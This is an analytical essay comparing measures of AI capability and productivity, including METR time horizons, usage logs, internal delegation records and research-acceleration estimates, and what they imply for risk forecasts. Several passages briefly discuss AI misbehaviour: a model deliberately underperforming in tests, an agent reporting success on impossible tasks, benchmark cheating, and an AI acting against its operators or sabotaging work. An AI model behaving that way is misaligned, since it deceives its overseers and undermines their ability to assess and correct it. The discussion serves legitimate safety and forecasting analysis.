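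Missed errors distort the comparison most, because they make the AI look better. An analyst who overlooks a third of the bad pages redoes fewer of them, so the average time falls to 1.55 hours, but one page in ten goes to the clinics with a serious mistake. In a study that recorded only time, this analyst would appear to gain more from AI than a careful colleague.

### Where the gaps come from

Six differences between the measures account for most of the disagreement. The table pairs each difference with a contrast from the earlier sections.

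| Difference | Contrast |
|---|---|
| What is measured | In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94% and observed exposure 33% |
| Which tasks enter the sample | OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks writing serving code |
| Who sets the standard | AI code passed automatic tests on 56% of problems, but maintainers would have merged it on 21% |
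| The reliability demanded | 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons |
| The context the human has | Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same issues |
| The date of the model | People with Claude Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with the older Opus 4.6 |

Measures of what people could use AI for and measures of what they do use it for can disagree even when they cover the same occupations. Adhikari (2026), in *AI Exposure vs. Realized AI Usage*, compared seven exposure scores with Claude use in 586 occupations. The rank correlations were between 0.49 and 0.64, so the scores put occupations in roughly the same order as usage did. The ordinary correlations, which also depend on the size of the differences, were only 0.22 to 0.36. Computer programmers used Claude far more than their exposure predicted, while payroll clerks, proofreaders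 and legal secretaries used it less than predicted. Adhikari attributes the low use in clerical jobs to rigid office systems and compliance rules. Some of the mismatch probably comes from the usage measure itself, which is an occupation's share of all Claude conversations, so a small occupation would have a small share even if everyone in it used Claude heavily.

Commenting on Anthropic's figures for AI-led research, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that delegating a task, automating it, automating a whole process and making faster progress are separate things, and that evidence of one is weak evidence of the next. He cites software engineering as a precedent, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. Those companies ship software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are better off.

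The choice of tasks can matter more than any other difference. METR (2026) reports that time horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an AI operates a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceive images poorly. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Some kinds of work may not have a meaningful horizon. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and the AI's success rate, although better-paid jobs should generally take longer.

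When several of these differences apply at once, their effects multiply. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, an AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of about 2.4 hours. That is the time someone new to the project would need. By METR's ratios, a maintainer would need between 8 and 29 minutes for the same work. The horizon of the same AI on the same kind of task can therefore be reported as 12 hours or as about a quarter of an hour, and neither figure accounts for whether the maintainer would accept the code.

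### Speedups of 1.2 times or 12 times

The largest disagreement about assistance is over how much time AI saves. Adhikari (2026), in *The AI Productivity Gap*, traces it through two estimates of AI's effect on US productivity. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.06 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Anthropic estimated 1.8 points, or 0.7 to 1.2 after adjusting for failed tasks and for bottlenecks in the rest of the work.

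Acemoglu took the time savings from two studies of 2022 and 2023. In one, professional writers with AI finished about 40% faster. In the other, the customer-support study, workers with AI resolved 14% more problems an hour by the estimate Acemoglu used. Adhikari gives a speedup of 1.2 to 1.6 times, with an average time saving of 27%, while Anthropic's chat logs gave a speedup of 9 to 12 times.

Both estimates start from the same accounting rule, which in Acemoglu's version is

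productivity gain ≈ s × φ × L × π

In Acemoglu's estimate, s, the share of wages paid for tasks that AI can do, is about 0.19; φ, the share of those tasks for which AI is worth its cost, is about 0.25; L, labour's share of national income, is about 0.65; and π, the average fraction of time saved, is about 0.27. These rounded values multiply to about 0.8% over ten years, reasonably close to the published total of 0.62%.

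Under the formula, π explains only part of the gap between the two estimates, although Adhikari attributes all of it to π because s is 18% to 20% in both. A tenfold speedup saves 90% of the time, which is only 3.3 times Acemoglu's 27%, while the estimates differ by a factor of 30. Two other choices matter as much as π.

One reason the estimates differ is φ, the share of the tasks AI can do for which it is worth using. Acemoglu assumed that share was about one in four. Anthropic applied no discount, reasoning that people wouldn't use Claude for a task if it weren't worthwhile. This makes Anthropic's estimate about four times as high.

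The other difference is how the estimates convert a speedup into output. Anthropic used the natural logarithm of the speedup in place of π. For a tenfold speedup, the logarithm is 2.3, about 8.5 times Acemoglu's 0.27. Multiplying by the factor of four from φ gives about 34, slightly more than the gap. The match is approximate because the rounded inputs don't reproduce either published total exactly.

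With π, the gain can never exceed the time the task used to take. The logarithm assumes that people do more of a task as it gets cheaper. If analyses of missed appointments become ten times as fast, it assumes the clinics keep spending the same amount on them and get ten times as many. That may be realistic for software, where companies have long lists of things they want to build, but a clinic group that needs one report a month gains much less from being able to get ten.

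The scope of the estimate is also unsettled, although the two figures for s agree. Anthropic counted only tasks with at least 200 observations in its data. Adhikari notes that without this threshold, Anthropic's estimate would be around 5 points a year. This is because the estimate counts the wages of everyone who does an included task, even people who have never used Claude.

Adhikari suggests that the speedups differ because people bring Claude the tasks it is good at, Claude is judging its own contribution, and models have improved since 2023. All three reasons are plausible, but the effect of better models is hard to estimate. METR found a 1.8-fold difference between two models from 2026, which shows how fast the answer can change. Yet experienced developers were slower with AI in early 2025, when models were already much better than the ones Acemoglu's studies used.

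Work outside the conversation may explain more of the disagreement than any of these. In Anthropic's data, the average chat replaced an estimated 3.1 hours of work, took 15 minutes and had a 67% chance of success, by Claude's judgement. The first two figures imply a speedup of 12.4 times. If the user redoes the failed third by hand, the expected time rises to about 1.3 hours (0.25 + 0.33 × 3.1) and the speedup drops to 2.4 times. Adding half an hour of review lowers it to about 1.7 times, just above the range from the experiments.

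This calculation is crude. Many failed chats still produce something useful, which would make the speedup higher. Failures are also more common on long tasks, which take longer to redo, and that would make it lower. Still, the calculation shows that the same AI could have a ratio of 12 in the logs and one below 2 in an experiment.

If the true speedup were 2 and everything else in Anthropic's estimate stayed the same, the effect on growth would be about half a percentage point a year, since the logarithm of 2 is 30% of the logarithm of 10. Applying Acemoglu's discount for cost as well would reduce it to about 0.14 points. So even if the two sides agreed on the speedup, their estimates would still differ by a factor of about four because they disagree about whether AI is worthwhile for people who don't yet use it, which a randomised trial among existing users couldn't answer.

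### Naam's comparison of benchmarks and company records

The largest disagreement about autonomous completion concerns time horizons. Naam argued in November 2026 that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are dozens of times longer than those OpenAI and Google see in their own research.

Naam uses the companies' data on internal work to estimate their agents' 80% horizon, the length of task at which they succeed 80% of the time. For comparison, Naam takes a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, and converts it into the model's expected 80% horizon on METR's tasks. For the same models, the benchmark horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. For *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, the ratios are 111 and 114.

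Naam also puts the benchmark horizon of the most capable AI as of 1 September at 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times the internal estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, so the internal estimates must be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If the smaller ratios were calculated from the same internal estimates, the matched models have benchmark horizons of six to seven hours.

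Twelve minutes may seem implausibly short for agents that complete nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks alone. We can roughly check that figure against the success rates that EconoTimes reports from OpenAI's November account. The next table shows the results of fitting METR's curve through the two rates for each month, with each group of tasks placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

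| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The result for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes. It is extrapolated from success rates on tasks of at least two hours, and two points can't show whether the curve has the right shape. The table also suggests why Naam finds such slow growth at 80%. The implied 80% horizon rose by about a quarter in seven months, while the 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. That is slower than the 3.6 months in recent reports on benchmarks, but still fast exponential growth. Critics and defenders of the benchmarks could both cite these data by choosing different success rates.

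### Impossible tasks

Critics have raised several objections, some of which Naam answers in an addendum. One is that people sometimes give agents impossible tasks. An agent may not have access to the data it needs, or a researcher may ask for a speedup that the hardware can't deliver. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks.

Even a small share of impossible tasks greatly shortens the horizon measured at 80% success. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The next table shows how much the measured horizons shrink, again with a slope of 0.6.

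| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon is shorter by a factor of | 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 5 |
| 18% | 1.7 | 14 |
| 20% | 1.8 | No task is short enough |

A fixed share below 20% shortens the 50% and 80% horizons each by a constant factor, so both would still grow at the same rate. If the share rose because researchers asked for more ambitious things, the 80% horizon would grow more slowly than the 50% horizon, as in OpenAI's data. Interventions unrelated to the agent's ability, such as a change of requirements, also shorten the measured horizons.

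Nobody has published the share of impossible tasks at OpenAI or Google, so such tasks could account for most of the gap or very little of it. The objection also doesn't help someone deciding whether to let an agent work alone, because they can't always tell in advance which tasks are impossible, and an agent that reports success on an impossible task does more harm than one that reports the problem.

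### The index and the models compared

A second objection is that the ECI may be the wrong index for this purpose. It covers many skills, and a model can gain points on it without getting better at long software tasks. The conversion also depends on METR's time horizon estimates for recent models, which are very uncertain. Cotra cites an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

This objection applies strongly to the ratios of 133 and 177. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would normally correspond to a 50% horizon of about 130 hours. At the time, METR considered any measurement above 16 hours on its tasks unreliable. If the best models' 50% horizon is about a working week, as Faisal reported, their 80% horizon is around eight hours. The ratio for OpenAI would then be about 40 instead of 133.

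The larger ratios also compare the most capable AI from any company with the agents that OpenAI and Google use. Critics have suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam can't rule this out, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, and Naam criticises the company for that. But a lead for Anthropic wouldn't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare like with like.

The index is less of a problem for those smaller ratios, though the task lengths are uncertain on both sides. Transformer objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its peers. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a timing error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a ratio of 33 could be anywhere from 14 to 76.

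Internal horizons of 9 and 12 minutes also fall in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes humans barely predicts how hard it is for an AI. If OpenAI's tasks are like METR's in this respect, a slight change in the success rates could move its 80% horizon to two minutes or to 30. A benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours would be about 200 times the two-minute horizon and about 13 times the 30-minute one.

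### What people choose to delegate

Another objection is that researchers choose what to delegate. Delegating a long task can be worthwhile even at a low success rate, so a low rate on long tasks could mean that researchers are using their agents sensibly. If researchers delegate harder work as agents improve, the recorded success rates also understate the agents' progress.

Omitting the tasks that researchers keep for themselves has the opposite effect, since agents would probably do worse on those. So selection is a good reason to distrust Naam's growth rate, but it doesn't clearly bias the internal horizon up or down.

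Differences in people's familiarity with the task could explain most of the gap. METR timed people who were new to each task. OpenAI's task lengths are estimates of how long a person would need, and that person may be a researcher who already knows the code. On a small set of its own issues, METR found that newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. If OpenAI's estimates do assume that knowledge, dividing the 33-fold gap by METR's ratio leaves a gap of 2 to 7 times, though the ratio may be quite different at OpenAI. A modest share of impossible tasks could account for the rest.

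### What survives

Naam's evidence suggests that a company that wants 80% of delegated tasks to succeed unaided may have to keep them to well under an hour, by its own staff's estimate, even if the benchmark horizon is most of a working day. The evidence doesn't show that METR's chart is wrong about the tasks it covers, but none of the objections makes the agents more reliable on the work that researchers actually give them.

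The claim that real progress is much slower than the benchmarks suggest has weaker support. It depends heavily on the 80% threshold, and the unaided success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI still rose from 13% to 35% in seven months. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues that even the strongest sceptical arguments are about the speed and scale of AI progress, not its direction. This is true of Naam's comparison. To measure the speed properly, OpenAI or Google could have people who don't know the code do a random sample of the delegated tasks. Their times would put the internal horizon in the same units as METR's, and the tasks that nobody completed would give a first estimate of how many are impossible.

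## Which measures bear on forecasts of risk

A company can decide what to delegate to agents by checking how often they succeed on its own tasks. Choosing a measure is harder for people who forecast risks from AI, because the right one depends on the harm they are considering.

### From the harm to the measure

Some harm could come from people with little skill who use AI to do something they couldn't do otherwise. The relevant measure for this risk is uplift, which is how much further such a person gets with AI than without it. The AI doesn't have to finish anything by itself, because the person can do the parts it can't and ask again when stuck. A benchmark that counts every unfinished attempt as a failure can therefore make a model look safer than it is. The most direct test is a trial that gives AI to some beginners and withholds it from others, on harmless tasks that need similar skills.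 Trials with experts are a poor substitute, since AI slowed down the experienced developers in METR's 2025 trial, while the least experienced workers gained the most in the customer-support study.

Unreliable help may be enough for misuse. An AI that succeeds one time in ten has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, if failures are independent. But the person still has to recognise which attempt succeeded, which is harder for a beginner.

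When an AI acts against its operators' wishes, nobody corrects its mistakes or supplies a missing password, and anyone who notices will try to stop it. The danger therefore depends on which long tasks it can complete alone, which is roughly what time horizons measure. Benchmark tasks have no opponent, so horizons could overstate what an AI could do against people who resist. They could also understate it, because sabotage doesn't have to meet a maintainer's standard for tidy code.

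Knowing that an AI can do something doesn't tell us whether it would try. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic treats misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, as a separate threat. It argues in part that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Time horizon measurements depend on the same assumption, because a model that deliberately did badly in tests would have a longer horizon than measured.

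Faster AI development would leave people less time to find and fix problems in each new model. The pace depends on the combined research labour of people and AI. If AI makes every researcher at a company three times as fast, the company gets three times the work done, even if no agent completes a task unaided. But if people still have to do a tenth of the original work, the gain from assistance can't exceed tenfold, and larger gains require AI that works alone.

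In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that catastrophe from its models automating research was very unlikely. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that models could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. METR also considered Anthropic's survey of its own staff weak evidence, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

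Forecasts of full automation leave the same gap. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that AI could build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more (Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*). Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the same date at a bit below 30%. The estimates differ, but under either one, AI could double the pace of progress well before people stop being involved in the research.

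### Where companies draw the line

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the policy's threshold for automated research is met if a model can do the work of the company's entire research and engineering staff for a similar price, or if the pace at which AI capabilities improve doubles, so that one year brings two years' worth of progress.

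The doubling is relative to both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it saw before such help. AI automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic can meet this test if it expects the doubling but hasn't observed it. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough, since other things also determine the pace.

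OpenAI and Google DeepMind have used similar pairs of thresholds. The table gives abridged wording from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Company | Threshold that assistance could meet | Threshold that requires autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress goes twice as fast, in substantial part because of AI | A model could replace all research staff at a competitive cost |
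| OpenAI | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | An AI agent outperforms human research scientists |
| Google DeepMind | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | AI could fully automate the work of any team improving AI, at a similar cost |

OpenAI's higher threshold can also be met if developing a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. This requires far more acceleration than Anthropic's doubling, so two companies with the same acceleration could announce different results. In its report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google now assesses AI research together with loss of control and separately from misuse.

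Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed on 26 October, that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after the fact. A week later it added that this had already happened once, and that it might "imminently meet" its threshold. On 9 November it judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The next day Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both judgements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is going.

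Relying on expectations makes sense if the observations come late. By the time a new model scores higher on benchmarks, the research behind it is months old. But Anthropic didn't disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, so nobody outside the company can check its judgement.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff was at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

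METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that pace.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. After October 2025, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast as in the baseline period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

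The result also depends on models the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that a single jump at Claude Mythos, followed by a return to the old pace, could fit the data from released models alone. Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits quite well. The difference matters for forecasting because a faster rate, unlike a single jump, continues.

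*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests two other possible explanations: Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, and Mythos may have used more computing power than the trend would predict. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration it measured. The benchmark explanation is harder to dismiss, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

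METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. It thought other factors had probably influenced the first part of the speedup, in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". If METR is right on both points, AI roughly doubled the pace of progress while people were still needed for the most important work. Anthropic's February argument had missed this possibility.

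Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

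A dispute over Anthropic's August risk report shows how a threshold can affect what a company publishes. In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, which was accurate but would have been just as accurate for an acceleration of 1.2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought it more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they had not.

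### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates their labour uplift at around tenfold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

Uplift here means a speedup of everything researchers do, including thinking and meetings. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold uplift as one where the company would be equally happy with no AI and staff who could do four hours' work in every hour. That is worth more than having four times as many staff, who would have to coordinate with one another.

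Cotra first splits progress into two sources. A model's effective compute is the computing power used to train it multiplied by the gains from better methods, which researchers call compute multipliers. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add. If a is the growth rate of the multipliers and k that of training compute, the overall rate is a + k. Suppose this doubles while k stays the same. The multipliers must then grow at

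2(a + k) − k = 2a + k

which is 2 + k/a times as fast as before. Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3 times corresponds to better methods having supplied between two-thirds and a half of the earlier progress. This step also assumes that a doubling on AECI means a doubling in the growth of effective compute.

The next step is from compute multipliers to labour. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so Cotra assumes that the rate at which they find multipliers is proportional to

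L^w × E^(1 − w)

where L is labour, E is computing power for experiments and w is the weight of labour. This is a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics. Cotra sets w to one half, which makes labour and computing power equally important. If E stays on its old trend, the labour uplift is then the square of the speedup in multipliers. Cotra widens that speedup to between 2 and 3, which gives an uplift of 4 to 9.

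The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose research input (labour and computing power combined) normally has to double every year to keep progress steady. Six months at twice the usual pace use up a year's worth of easy ideas, so finding the next ones takes twice the input. Normal growth over those six months supplies a factor of 1.4, and AI has to supply the other 1.4. If labour and computing power have equal weights, the required labour uplift rises from 4 to 8. At three times the usual pace, it would rise from 9 to 36. These numbers are invented, and Cotra doesn't use them but settles on "maybe" tenfold.

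The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The table shows the labour uplift assuming that better methods accounted for half of the earlier progress, before adjusting for ideas becoming harder to find.

| Overall pace compared with baseline | Labour weight 2/3 | Labour weight 1/2 | Labour weight 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 2 times | 5.2 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 times | 11 | 25 | 125 |

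All three rows fall within the range that wouldn't have surprised METR. If AI caused only 80% of a doubling, the middle figure drops from 9 to 6.8. The figures also depend on the baseline. Cotra describes a comparison with the previous twelve months, while METR's baseline covers the 19 months from March 2024.

Equal weights are convenient, but the public evidence doesn't determine what the weights should be. METR found no bottleneck in computing power or data holding back Anthropic's progress. That suggests labour's weight may be more than half, which would make the current uplift smaller than Cotra estimates. It would also make the outlook more worrying, because each further gain in labour would speed up progress by more than equal weights imply.

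The form of the equation may matter more than the weights. A Cobb–Douglas function implies that enough labour can always make up for a lack of computing power. Economists also use functions in which the inputs are poorer substitutes for each other. In a common one, with equal weights and half the elasticity of substitution of Cobb–Douglas, unlimited labour could at most double the rate at which researchers find multipliers. Anthropic could then reach the factor of 2.5 to 3 only if it also had more computing power for experiments than its old trend implied, or got more out of each experiment. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is different from computing power for experiments. If computing power for experiments had risen to twice its trend, equal weights in the Cobb–Douglas function would imply a labour uplift of 2 to 4.5 instead of 4 to 9.

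Kwa infers that coding agents more than double researchers' output, starting from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. A commenter on Kwa's post points out that if coding had taken half of researchers' time and the other half were a strict bottleneck, useful code output could at most double. An eightfold rise means that the bottleneck isn't strict, that coding took more than half of their time, or that much of the extra code has little value.

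According to Anthropic's own index, AI led about 26% of the company's research and development in August. Even if that part took no human time, people would have to be 7.4 times as fast at everything else for a tenfold gain overall. This makes Cotra's tenfold figure look high for August but doesn't refute it, because the index describes the work people do now, which may not be the work they would do without AI. AI may also have taken on more by October.

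Cotra cites as support informal reports from Anthropic staff, who estimate that internal models give them about a 12-fold uplift. People's impressions of their own speed have been unreliable before. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent estimated a twofold gain in value in March 2026 and expected a 2.5-fold gain a year later. Anthropic's staff have better models, but that alone would hardly explain such a large difference. If METR's central estimate is right, a severalfold labour uplift seems likely, but the evidence can't distinguish fourfold from tenfold.

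Cotra warns that the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Better models would speed up the researchers, who would then build better models sooner. But new ideas also get harder to find, which slows progress. In the invented example with a twofold speedup, the labour uplift would have to double every six months just to keep the pace from falling.

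### How the forecasts have held up

On 14 January, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a range of about 15 to 40 hours. Weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours, half the predicted value, with more than ten months of the year left. Opus 4.6 also solved 14 of the 19 tasks that METR's researchers thought would take people over eight hours, though it solved only four reliably. By 5 March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

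Reports in November put the best models at about a working week, which matches the top of Cotra's January range and makes the March guess look too high. However, Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. The two guesses are closer than they seem, because going from 24 hours to 100 takes about two doublings, or seven months at the recent rate.

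Forecasts of research acceleration have arguably missed by more. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's central estimate is 1.8, even when only 80% of the acceleration is attributed to AI. The measurement is so uncertain that Greenblatt could still be nearly right.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, uses both measures. Its forecasting model projects time horizons to an "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. It then estimates how much such an AI would speed up research and how that speedup would affect the next models. Within three months of publishing the model, the group shortened its timelines, and Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029.

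Such a forecast depends on how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs, which nobody has observed. A 40-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months. If coding projects require a horizon of 20 working years, it would take three years. Changing the required horizon can therefore move the date by more than any plausible correction to METR's timings.

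The two measures can also give opposite impressions of the same scenario. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. In November, Mowshowitz judged that the acceleration METR had found was several months ahead of the scenario.

Other forecasters extrapolate from companies' own data. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's index of AI-led work and projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. The index had risen so fast by August that almost any curve fitted to it is steep. But AI presumably takes over the easiest work first, so the rise may slow.

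Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also looks at revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of 8-fold early in 2026. Revenue is hard to fake and reflects what customers find useful, but it doesn't separate assistance from finished work, because customers pay for both.

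### The measures compared as predictors

A good predictor of risk would measure what the AI does without people, on the relevant kind of work and at the reliability the risk requires. It would also give early warning and be hard to manipulate. None of the measures meets all of these criteria.

| Measure | Human removed? | Reliability | Coverage | Timing | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
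| Exposure ratings | No | Not tested | Nearly all occupations | Very early | A new rubric changes the result |
| Usage logs | Unclear | Judged by AI | What people bring to one product | After adoption | So does a new classifier |
| Time horizons | Yes | 50% or 80% | Mostly software | Early | Training on similar tasks, cheating |
| Professional review | Yes | By an employer's standard | Small samples | Soon after release | Training on published tasks |
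| Records of delegated work | Sometimes | On tasks people chose | One company | Soon after the work | The company decides what to publish |
| Controlled trials | No | Counts time for repairs | A few tasks and people | Late | Participants avoid working without AI |
| Research acceleration | No | Not measured | One company's models | Late | Tuned benchmarks, redactions |

Whether a measure comes early or late depends on the risk. A controlled trial takes months, which is too slow to keep up with the best models, but it can still provide warning of misuse if it shows, before a model's wide release, that the model helps beginners. Exposure ratings come earliest but are nearly useless for any of the three risks, because they don't show what an AI can complete or what a malicious beginner could do with it.

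A company may also have reasons to overstate or understate a figure, such as wanting a high benchmark score for a launch and a low acceleration estimate for a safety report. Measures that outsiders can repeat offer some protection against this, which is a reason to prefer trials run by independent researchers and benchmarks with unpublished tasks.

### Time horizons or data from real work

There is a strong case for using time horizons as the leading indicator where the risk comes from AI acting alone. They measure what AI does without people, they go back to 2019 on a single scale, and METR can measure a new model before anyone adopts it. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, uses them to support a median forecast of about three years to artificial general intelligence. It puts the growth in horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts that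 growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The figures reported in November did not show this slowdown, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is almost exactly tenfold growth a year.

A steeper horizon trend is weak evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. The growth rate had already roughly doubled by 2025, and the essay connects this to reinforcement learning. A forecaster who took the steeper curve as a sign of automated research would have warned of it more than a year early.

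Time horizons may also stop being meaningful at the task lengths that matter most. Cotra points out that a one-hour bug fix is hard to divide among several people, while a month-long project can usually be split into parts. If an AI can reliably do 80-hour tasks, a team of AIs might make progress on projects of any size, with some planning the work and others carrying it out. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since splitting up a six-month project well might take two months. But even partial success could let AI take on projects much longer than its measured horizon. This would matter as much for an AI acting against its operators as for one doing research. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

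The kind of task can matter more than its length. Redwood Research expects that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. AI research includes plenty of such tasks, like making a training script run faster, but choosing which experiment to run isn't one of them. A forecaster who applied the horizon for one kind of task to all AI research would make a large error.

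Supporters of real-work data can argue that they already include these differences, and can cite Naam's comparison as a sign of how misleading horizons can be about work inside the companies. Such data also come closer to measuring what matters for forecasts of faster AI development, because they can include the gains from assistance. An unaided success rate would miss those gains, as a horizon does, so forecasters would also need data on researchers' hours and the use of computing power for experiments.

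For that risk, the case for real-work data is stronger, provided that outsiders can see the data, which at present they mostly can't. Anyone with access to a released model can test it on a benchmark, but only the companies can measure their own research, and they decide how much of it to show. Even inside Anthropic, the data did not provide timely warning of at least one acceleration.
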